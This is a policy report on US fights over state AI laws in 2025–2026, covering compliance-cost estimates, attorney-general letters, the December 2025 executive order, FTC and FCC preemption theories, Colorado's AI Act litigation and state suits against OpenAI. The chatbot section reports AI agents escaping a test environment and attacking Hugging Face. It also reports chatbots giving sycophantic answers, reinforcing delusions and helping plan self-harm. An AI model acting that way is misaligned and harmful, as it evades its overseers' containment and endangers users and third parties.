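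The most transparent estimate comes from California, which commissioned economists to estimate the cost of new rules under its privacy law. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes their method. After talking to people in the industry, the economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess the risks of how it uses personal data. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, that comes to $6,768. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or roughly $22,000 to $33,000. Their estimate for risk assessments alone ranged from $89 million to $354 million in the first year, depending on how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do them.

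Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and suspects that these are too low. He asked three chatbots to play the part of a compliance officer, and two of them produced guesses of 400 to 580 hours for a first risk assessment. He also cites a 2018 federal audit, which found that one agency had understated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million and another had overstated its own by more than 12 million hours.

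California's economists also did not estimate the cost of differences between states. Suppose a company has spent $6,768 on its Californian assessment and a second state then requires one. Complying might cost the company another $6,768 if that state insists on a different method and different definitions, but almost nothing if it accepts the same document. The case for preemption depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

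Opponents of state laws more often cite much larger numbers from a study of Colorado's 2024 law against AI discrimination. Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, calculated that the law would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. It assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and healthcare, and used a model of the state's economy to calculate the effects. It chose 1% partly because little data was available, and the model's output is not evidence that the law would raise costs by that much. The institute also left out most effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination.

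Its other headline figure, about 30,000 lost jobs in the technology sector and beyond, depends on a bigger assumption. The institute started with research showing that the amount raised in an average venture capital deal fell by 39.6% after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It applied that fall to venture investment in Colorado and got a loss of 764 jobs. It then assumed that the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth would shrink by about 40%, which raised the loss to 30,359 jobs, about forty times as many. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun by a critic of the law, repeats the larger figure without the smaller one. The GDPR is also an odd choice of evidence against a patchwork, since it is a single law for the whole European Union.

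The US Chamber then scaled the results up to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards report that a 1% fall in productivity could eliminate 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They wrongly say that the Common Sense Institute "projects" such a fall in Colorado. The institute borrowed the 1% from the James Madison Institute, which had estimated a $38 billion loss for Florida, and noted that the Florida estimate rested solely on that assumption. The Chamber's estimate also assumes that Colorado's requirements apply everywhere, which would be one strict national rule rather than a patchwork of state laws.

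The Fortune commentary cites "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. This appears to be the 17.22% figure that the App Association takes from an EU-funded study. That study looked at the cost of complying with regulation at all, not the cost of complying with differing state laws. The association says the full financial effect of those differences "remains unclear".

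Surveys offer more relevant evidence, but they measure worry rather than spending. CIO Dive reported that 65% of small businesses in a Chamber poll were concerned about the cost of complying with different state laws on technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. One-third said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California. Such fears can do harm by themselves. The Colorado Sun piece cites a report by the state's Chamber of Commerce foundation that companies of all sizes reconsidered plans to invest in Colorado after the law passed, even though it had not yet taken effect.

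This is decent evidence that AI rules cost money and burden small companies most, but poor evidence of how much the differences between states add to that cost. The added cost could still be large, since nobody in this debate has measured it well.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, reply to the complaint that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with European laws much stricter than any state's. This is a fair reply to Google or Meta, but a weaker one to a start-up with six employees and no customers in Europe. A legislature could exempt such a company, however, without any need for preemption.

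### Bonta's letter

Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, wrote to the leaders of Congress on 21 November 2025, four days before the joint letter, which he also signed. His short letter opposed any language in the defence bill that would limit the states' authority over AI (California Attorney General, 2025). He asked Congress to focus on national defence and on service members and their families, and not to let the AI industry use the bill to escape state law.

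Bonta's main demand, more specific than anything in the joint letter, was that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further where they needed to. He argued that states had often supplied the model for later federal laws, and that California had just passed transparency rules for the most advanced AI models. He also reminded Congress that AI companies already had to obey the state's ordinary laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, on which his office had issued guidance.

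Bonta argued that regulation and growth can go together, pointing out that California had the world's fourth-largest economy and 32 of the top 50 AI companies, as well as the first comprehensive state privacy law. This is evidence against the claim that state rules drive the industry away, since AI companies gathered in California despite years of privacy regulation.

The figure is weaker evidence about the AI laws he was defending, because the transparency law would not take effect until January 2026. Where a company is based also doesn't show much about what the rules cost, because moving would not necessarily free it from them. A business in Texas with customers in California may have to follow California's rules too. The figure also counts the industry's leaders, while the argument for preemption is mostly about small companies.

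Bonta did not discuss the burden California's laws place on companies or residents elsewhere. A federal floor would not resolve that complaint, because California could keep adding requirements and national companies would often follow them everywhere. Supporters of a floor would say this is how good rules spread. Gabriel Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent legislatures working in parallel try ideas that a single regulator never would. He wants Congress to set minimum rules on the risks it is best placed to handle, such as national security, and let the states go beyond them.

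### Weiser's letter

Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, agreed with much of the industry's complaint. In June 2024, weeks after his state's AI law passed, he joined Governor Jared Polis and the state senate's majority leader in publicly promising to revise it. In May 2025, he told a state senate committee that the law was still "problematic" and that the legislature should delay it by a year (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). In August, he warned that it could push businesses out of the state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

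Weiser's main objection was that the law put heavy duties on businesses that merely use AI. An employer that bought a program for sorting job applications might have had to carry out impact assessments, although the law made exceptions for small businesses. Weiser would have required such an employer only to disclose its use of AI, and would have required the developer to test the program. He also wanted to exempt young companies with no more than $10 million in capital and $5 million in revenue. And he worried that policing everyone who used AI would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

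He also doubted that legislators should target AI itself. In a speech published as the Colorado Attorney General's *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), he described how Citigroup had used tools to discriminate against credit applicants with Armenian surnames. The tools did not use AI, so a law limited to AI would have missed them, but the general law on fair lending covered them. He read the summer's ban charitably, as an attempt to make states legislate about harms rather than a technology. But he opposed it because he thought ten years was far too long and companies might have used the wording to claim immunity even from general laws.

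Weiser wrote to Congress between 25 November, the date of the joint letter he quotes, and 11 December, when Trump signed the executive order he calls a draft. He repeated a warning from his speech that state action could create "a patchwork quilt of obligations and unnecessary and burdensome costs", and gave Colorado's law as the example. He wrote that Congress should override state authority "in most areas" if it passed robust and protective rules for AI and let attorneys general enforce them. He had taken the same position on data privacy in 2019.

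He set firm limits on the offer. He wrote that a broad ban without federal rules would make known dangers worse and might let companies escape responsibility for harm. He had recently met parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and chatbots. He argued that the remedy for a bad state law was to improve it, as he was urging Colorado to do, and not to stop every state from protecting its residents. Colorado's legislature has since moved to replace its AI law with a narrower one, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported.

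Polis had been more willing to give up state power. He had at first supported a federal moratorium, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025), and still wanted a national framework in December. The two Colorado Democrats agreed that their state's AI law needed fixing, but disagreed over whether Congress should block state AI laws before it had passed its own rules.

Weiser was willing to oppose a bare ban. He had helped lead the May letter, when he said in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025) that Congress's failure to lead was "forcing states to act". He gave no reason for not signing the joint letter in November, but one guess is that he disagreed with its praise for the states as "laboratories of democracy". Weiser had called state action a "second best strategy" and did not use that phrase, though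 Bonta did.

### A floor or uniform rules

Suppose Congress required developers of hiring software to test it for discrimination, and let attorneys general sue those who did not. Suppose California then wanted to let rejected applicants appeal to a person. Under Bonta's approach, the federal law would be a minimum, so California could add the right of appeal, and an employer with offices in ten states might have to offer it in some and not in others. Under Weiser's plan, California could not add it if hiring were one of the areas Congress took over. Bonta could still sue a developer that skipped the test, and developers would have the same duties across the country.

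| If Congress passed | Bonta | Weiser | Joint letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad ban with no federal rules | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Strong minimum rules that states could exceed | In favour | Unclear, since differing state rules would remain | No position |
| Strong uniform rules that attorneys general could enforce | Opposed | In favour, in most areas | No position |
| Strong uniform rules that only a federal agency could enforce | Opposed | Probably opposed | No position |

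The joint letter needed all 36 signatures to become NAAG policy. If it had accepted uniform federal rules, Bonta might not have signed, and Raúl Labrador of Idaho, who objected to federal control on principle, surely would not have. Demanding that federal rules be only a floor would have ruled out the compromise that Weiser wanted and that other signers might one day accept. So the letter only opposed broad preemption and offered Congress the states' help, an offer that Weiser quoted with approval in his own letter.

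The best argument for a floor is that Congress may pass a weak law, or a good one that goes out of date, and then fail to fix it. Weiser's own speech gives the example of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It was meant to help young internet companies. He complained that it was too broad and had hardly changed while those companies became giants, which now use it to resist lawsuits. A uniform AI law could become outdated in the same way, and under his plan the states could not make up for it.

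Weiser would reduce this danger by basing federal law on general principles, such as transparency and reliable testing, instead of detailed instructions. An attorney general could then apply an existing principle to a new product without waiting for Congress. But 56 attorneys general might interpret the same principle differently, and companies would again face some of the patchwork until the courts settled its meaning. Detailed rules would be more uniform but would go out of date sooner.

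A federal floor protects residents if Congress does too little, but it doesn't help a small company that must keep track of fifty legislatures. States could ease the problem by copying one another's definitions and accepting one another's paperwork, and Weiser urged them to make their laws work together. But twenty states have twenty definitions of the same privacy terms, which suggests that states will not do this reliably on their own.

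Both men have since opposed particular federal bills. In June 2026 Bonta led 18 attorneys general and state agencies against a privacy bill that he said would have replaced California's law with weaker protections (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation*, 2026). Weiser's offer to accept uniform federal rules depends on their being strong enough, and he joined the opponents of a bill on children's online safety (Colorado Attorney General, *Weiser joins coalition opposing KIDS Act, supports stronger online protections for children*).

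## The executive order of December 2025, the agencies and the courts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the day after the House passed a defence bill without a ban on state AI laws. Congress had by then twice declined to override the states. Trump asked it to reconsider and told federal agencies to act against state AI laws in the meantime, using lawsuits, grant conditions and their existing statutory powers.

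### What Trump ordered

The US attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to the text in the Federal Register. That is a political test, so the task force would still need a legal ground for each case. The order suggested arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allowed challenges to laws the US attorney general judged unlawful on other grounds.

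The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify those the task force should challenge. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", which is how the order characterised Colorado's law against AI discrimination. It also had to include laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. California's transparency law could be listed if the administration argued that requiring developers to publish their safety practices is compelled speech.

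The order also revived the Senate's idea of using broadband money. By 11 March, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had to publish a notice denying "non-deployment funds" to states with onerous AI laws. These funds are the part of a state's BEAD grant left after it has paid to build networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could then qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

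The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, until 11 March to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws, within 90 days after Commerce published its list. The order required officials to consult David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, on nearly all of this work.

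Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a federal law for Congress that would override state AI laws. The draft could not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and other AI infrastructure (except through general permitting reforms), or state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list, which could cost the state its broadband money. The law firm ZwillGen therefore described the exemptions too broadly when it told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that child safety was "explicitly carved out" of the federal preemption efforts.

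### What changed from the leaked draft

The November draft, transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO*, had a more aggressive title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". It gave the same agencies almost the same jobs and deadlines. The biggest change in the December order was the added list of exemptions.

The draft attacked California and Colorado by name. It called California's transparency law "complex and burdensome" and said it rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe. It also accused unnamed people of inciting such laws as part of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", that is, of using fear to get rules that suited them. The final order dropped the passages on California and regulatory capture and named only Colorado.

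Other edits narrowed the order slightly. The draft would have let the task force challenge state AI laws in general, while the final order limits it to laws that conflict with federal policy. The draft would also have denied the broadband funds to states with any "AI laws" that Commerce identified. The final order changed this to "onerous AI laws", presumably because it also lets Commerce list state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

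The November letter from the attorneys general reached Congress between the leak of the executive order and its signing, and the child safety exemption addressed one of the letter's main complaints. No evidence links the letter to the exemption. Senator Blackburn, the governors and many others had made the same complaint, and negotiators in Congress were reportedly discussing a similar exemption for the defence bill.

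### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Supremacy Clause does not cover executive orders. An order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, which does not include state officials. If a company had stopped obeying a California AI law on 12 December, the order would have given it no defence if Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued. ZwillGen therefore advised that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened. When the draft leaked, Axios had written in *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) that an order would have "far less teeth than legislation".

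Federal agencies can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given them. In a 1986 case against the FCC, the Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" without authority from Congress, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) quoted that passage to the FTC. The administration therefore had to find a legal basis in the Constitution or an existing statute.

The interstate commerce argument needs no new statute, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce and courts read that grant as also limiting what states can do to that commerce. But judges rarely have the data to weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. The argument also became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in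 other states.

Few federal AI rules exist, which weakens the argument that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. A First Amendment claim could succeed against some disclosure laws, but a court would have to consider what each law requires a company to say.

The broadband condition raises a different problem, because an agency can impose only the grant conditions that Congress has authorised. Congress can authorise conditions that relate to the programme's purpose and do not coerce the states. A commentator quoted by longform.social said the most interesting question was how NTIA would explain the "germaneness" of AI laws to broadband. The order tried to address this by requiring the notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded networks. The link looks weak, since a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines, for example, does not make it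 harder to build broadband networks.

### What the order had produced by late 2026

Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, set up the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. It had filed no lawsuits by March, partly because, under the order, Commerce was expected to identify the laws first, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce's list, the broadband notice and the FTC's statement were all more than a month overdue.

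| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task force | 10 January 2026 | Started on 9 January |
| List of onerous state laws | 11 March | Missing on 24 April and probably still missing in September |
| Notice on broadband money | 11 March | States still waiting for full guidance on 30 September |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July, still only a proposal in late November |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Not due until Commerce publishes the list |
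| Recommendation to Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

Axios reported that the White House was also working informally, calling state legislators and intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. The White House needs no legal theory to make such calls, and no court can review them. The calls also came before the bills became law, when attorneys general had nothing to enforce or defend.

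On 24 April, without waiting for the list, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado. In August it supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views in someone else's case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A federal judge was then considering whether to block the law, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

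The Minnesota case put the department on the opposite side from many attorneys general of both parties, who had pressed technology companies over deepfake pornography a year earlier. The case also shows that the order's exemptions do little to restrict litigation.

On 29 November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department announced a separate AI task force that month to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

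The broadband condition potentially involved far more money than the Senate's version, which had offered $500 million in new money. In June 2025 NTIA had made states rebid their projects with priority for the lowest cost. *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026), from the government-affairs firm Stateside, reports that states planned to spend $18.2 billion on infrastructure, leaving an estimated $22.5 billion. Other estimates of the remainder are $20 billion and $21 billion.

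NTIA kept postponing its guidance on how states could use the leftover funds. In March its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments. On 30 June she promised the guidance "this summer", as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported. At the start of September NTIA assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had left out, then said further guidance would not come right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

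*Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators, including Democrats, Republicans and one independent, were pressing for the guidance at the end of that month. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led the group. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep the money, but Stateside found in September that it was still unclear how his department would enforce the AI condition. The uncertainty may have discouraged some legislatures from passing AI laws, but the delay affected states whether or not they had such laws, which gave their senators a reason to complain.

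### The FCC's inquiry

The FCC had raised the subject in September 2025, before Trump signed the order. It asked if it should consider whether state or local AI laws were "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting" companies from providing wireline telecommunications services. The wording matters because Congress has authorised the FCC to override state rules that keep companies out of telecommunications. Several commenters urged the FCC to go further and declare state AI laws preempted.

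In December, 23 attorneys general asked the FCC to "stand down and allow Congress to first decide" whether to preempt any state AI laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* dates their reply 19 December, but Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* dates it 17 December. Robinson+Cole also describes the FCC's inquiry as a notice that it would preempt state laws, but the FCC had only asked about preemption.

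The attorneys general argued that "AI" is a broad, undefined term covering many information services that the FCC has no power to regulate. They listed much the same state laws as in the November letter and said none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. This is a strong argument, because a law such as a ban on landlords pooling their data to set rents does not prevent anyone from providing telephone service.

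The attorneys general were consistent in asking the FCC to wait for Congress and asking Congress not to preempt state AI laws, because they accepted that Congress had the power to preempt them. The request to wait for Congress also made the reply easy for Colorado's Phil Weiser to sign, since he would accept uniform federal rules if Congress made them strong enough.

Only two Republicans signed, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Derek Brown of Utah, compared with 11 for the November letter. The other nine may have been reluctant to oppose Trump so soon after he signed the order. But the Democratic attorneys general of New York and Michigan, who had signed in November, didn't sign either, so the lack of a signature is poor evidence that an attorney general had come to favour preemption.

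### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish its proposed statement on 1 July 2026, and took comments until 31 July. The statement is nine pages long, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

The FTC started from the premise that AI companies lead customers to expect the best and most accurate answers their systems can give. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as equity between groups, may deceive those customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deception, and the FTC said that trying to comply with a state law is no excuse. The FTC concluded that a state law requiring such deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is "impliedly preempted", according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC views ordinary AI errors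 differently because they come from technical limits, not from a decision to pursue a hidden goal.

Suppose a program ranks job applicants partly by unbroken years of work, which lowers the rank of many women who took time off to raise children. The developer changes the ranking to avoid a discrimination claim. Under the FTC's theory, an employer who bought the program expecting the original ranking might have a complaint if the developer kept the change secret.

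The FTC itself pointed out a serious weakness in the theory. In a summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it acknowledged that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by describing its model's aims truthfully. The developer could tell employers that it adjusts rankings to prevent discrimination. It would then comply with both the state law and Section 5, and the two would conflict only if the state law also required secrecy.

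Attorneys general led by Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts disputed both parts of the theory in their comment of 31 July. They denied that an AI system has neutral outputs for a state law to distort. Developers shape the outputs from the start by choosing training data and adjusting the model's behaviour, and they deliberately block some accurate answers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general also argued that customers expect a product to comply with the law. They cited a company that agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older job applicants. The example is awkward for the FTC because, under the agency's reasoning, quietly correcting such software to comply with federal law would seem to be deceptive too.

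They pointed out that the FTC had conceded that its statute "does not expressly preempt state law". They said only Congress and the courts could decide whether it did, and that states had applied their own anti-discrimination and consumer-protection laws alongside the FTC Act since it was passed. A policy statement, which announces how an agency reads the law, could encourage companies to challenge state laws, but a judge would not have to follow it.

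No Republican attorney general joined the comment. Its opening names 21 offices, all held by Democrats, although Minnesota's signature is missing. North Carolina, which had helped lead the November letter, is not among them. Federal preemption by an agency had become tied to a dispute about discrimination, which may have put off Republicans who would still defend a state's right to regulate AI. Weiser signed the comment, which calls the states "laboratories of democracy", so it is less likely that this phrase kept him from signing in November.

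Others objected on different grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a civil liberties group, said that complying with state consumer protections is not deceptive and that the FTC cannot preempt state laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wanted the proposal withdrawn. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute shared the FTC's concern that state laws threaten free speech, but were wary of federal regulators deciding what makes a model "accurate". Their objection applies even if the FTC is right about Colorado, because a future commission could use the same power to enforce a different idea of accuracy.

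### Colorado's AI Act and the lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers of AI systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It covered unintended effects as well as deliberate bias. Developers had to tell their customers about a system's risks. Businesses generally had to assess a system's effects, tell people when it was helping to make a decision about them and offer a way to appeal. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the law. After a delay, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

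xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law was unconstitutional and asking the judge to block it. The Justice Department intervened 15 days later with its own complaint. It was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). Weiser now had to defend a law that he had himself called "problematic". His office declined to comment, Reuters reported.

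The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits states' power to treat people differently by race or sex. In its announcement, it objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional effects on protected groups while exempting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its civil rights division, said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion.

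In the hiring example, the department would argue that the developer can protect women only by treating applicants differently according to sex. Adding points to women's scores would treat applicants differently, but the developer could instead stop scoring all applicants on unbroken years of work, which would not require knowing anyone's sex. The complaint about the diversity exemption is more direct, because it concerns different treatment that the law expressly allowed.

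This theory would not have helped the administration much against other state AI laws. Utah's disclosure rule and California's safety reporting rules do not require companies to consider race or sex, so the department would need a different argument to override them.

### Why Colorado rewrote the law

No court ruled on either complaint before Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law focuses on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). EPIC complained that the law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

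The timing makes federal pressure look important. Polis signed the new law 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department intervened. Colorado was also the only state that Trump's order had named, so it had particular reason to worry about its broadband money. Legislators had had two years to fix the old law but had only postponed it.

But the effort to change the law began long before the lawsuits. State leaders had promised revisions within weeks of its passage, and companies had lobbied for them ever since. Legislators were already trying to amend the law when xAI sued. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) interpreted the suit as a sign of growing concern that legislators would not finish before 30 June. That deadline explains the timing of the legislative effort at least as well as the lawsuits do.

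The new law also fits Weiser's complaint that the old one placed too many demands on businesses that only use AI. But he had wanted developers to test their products, and the new law drops the testing requirements, which suggests that the legislature went further in loosening the law than he had proposed. Federal pressure may have helped opponents of regulation win that concession, but two years of lobbying by companies may have helped too.

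Colorado would probably have weakened the law even without Trump's order. The lawsuits may have made legislators less willing to postpone it again or to keep its more demanding parts. The replacement earned Colorado little federal goodwill. Seven weeks after Polis signed it, the FTC cited the state's "recently revised" act as a law that might lead companies to deceive their customers. That argument fitted the old law better, since the new one requires companies to tell people about an AI system, which is hard to describe as misleading them.

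## State investigations and lawsuits over chatbots

While federal agencies looked for ways to override state AI laws, attorneys general investigated and sued chatbot makers, mostly under laws that do not mention AI. The signers of the November letter wanted states to keep the power to enforce existing laws and the power to pass new ones. Congress had taken away neither when the attorneys general brought these cases, so the cases can only show which of the two they needed.

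### The letter to 13 AI companies

On 10 December 2025, the day before Trump signed his executive order, 42 attorneys general announced that they had written to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and nine other companies about harmful conversations with chatbots. Two Republicans, from Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and two Democrats, from New Jersey and Massachusetts, led the effort. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) cites conversations that led to mental health struggles, self-harm and violence. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, had signed neither of the year's letters to Congress against a ban on state AI laws.

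The attorneys general wanted safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings. They also asked companies to notify users exposed to harmful "sycophantic or delusional" answers and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes and were to arrange meetings with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices.

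The letter relied on existing state law. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the attorneys general said companies already had duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. They also called the harmful answers "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users.

The letter could not compel the companies to do anything, and it is unclear how many of the 13 made the commitment. But it put them on notice, because a company that later claimed not to have known about a danger would have to account for a letter from most of the country's attorneys general describing it.

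### The subpoena to OpenAI

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reported that the group had 42 members, the same number that had signed the December letter. Colorado helped lead the investigation, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

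The subpoena, a legal demand that a court can enforce, sought documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of consumer and health data, and its treatment of children and the elderly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). It also covered the company's models and internal policies. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, identified the states' consumer-protection statutes as the legal basis.

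OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public four days earlier. Companies that do this must tell investors about serious legal risks, which gave the states some extra leverage. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively" and that it already had measures to protect its customers, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The investigation was still open in October.

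The states had a second worry after July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general (2026), all Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the attack. One was Derek Brown of Utah, whose AI task force has OpenAI as a partner. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month.

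### Florida's suit

Kentucky had brought the first state case against a chatbot company earlier in 2026, when it sued the maker of Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Altman personally.

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on a product that feigns compassion while collecting their data. OpenAI meanwhile told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", a claim Uthmeier argues the company knew was untrue.

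The complaint has ten counts. Four are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, and orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately comment.

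Florida's act is a general statute, but it treats a breach of certain other laws as an unfair practice. Uthmeier could therefore base the data claim on the standards of a federal law on children's online privacy while suing only under Florida law.

### The October suits and those that followed

Eight more states sued on 14 October. Seven of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) have Republican attorneys general, while Arizona's is a Democrat. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that each state filed in its own courts, but that the states shared lawyers and their complaints contained large identical passages.

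The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while it was giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and helping people plan suicide or violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Montana brings a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

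The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It told the Associated Press that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average is a weak defence because the alleged harm falls on a minority of vulnerable users. The company also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

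The suits have since spread:

| State | Date in 2026 | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | Unfair and deceptive practices |
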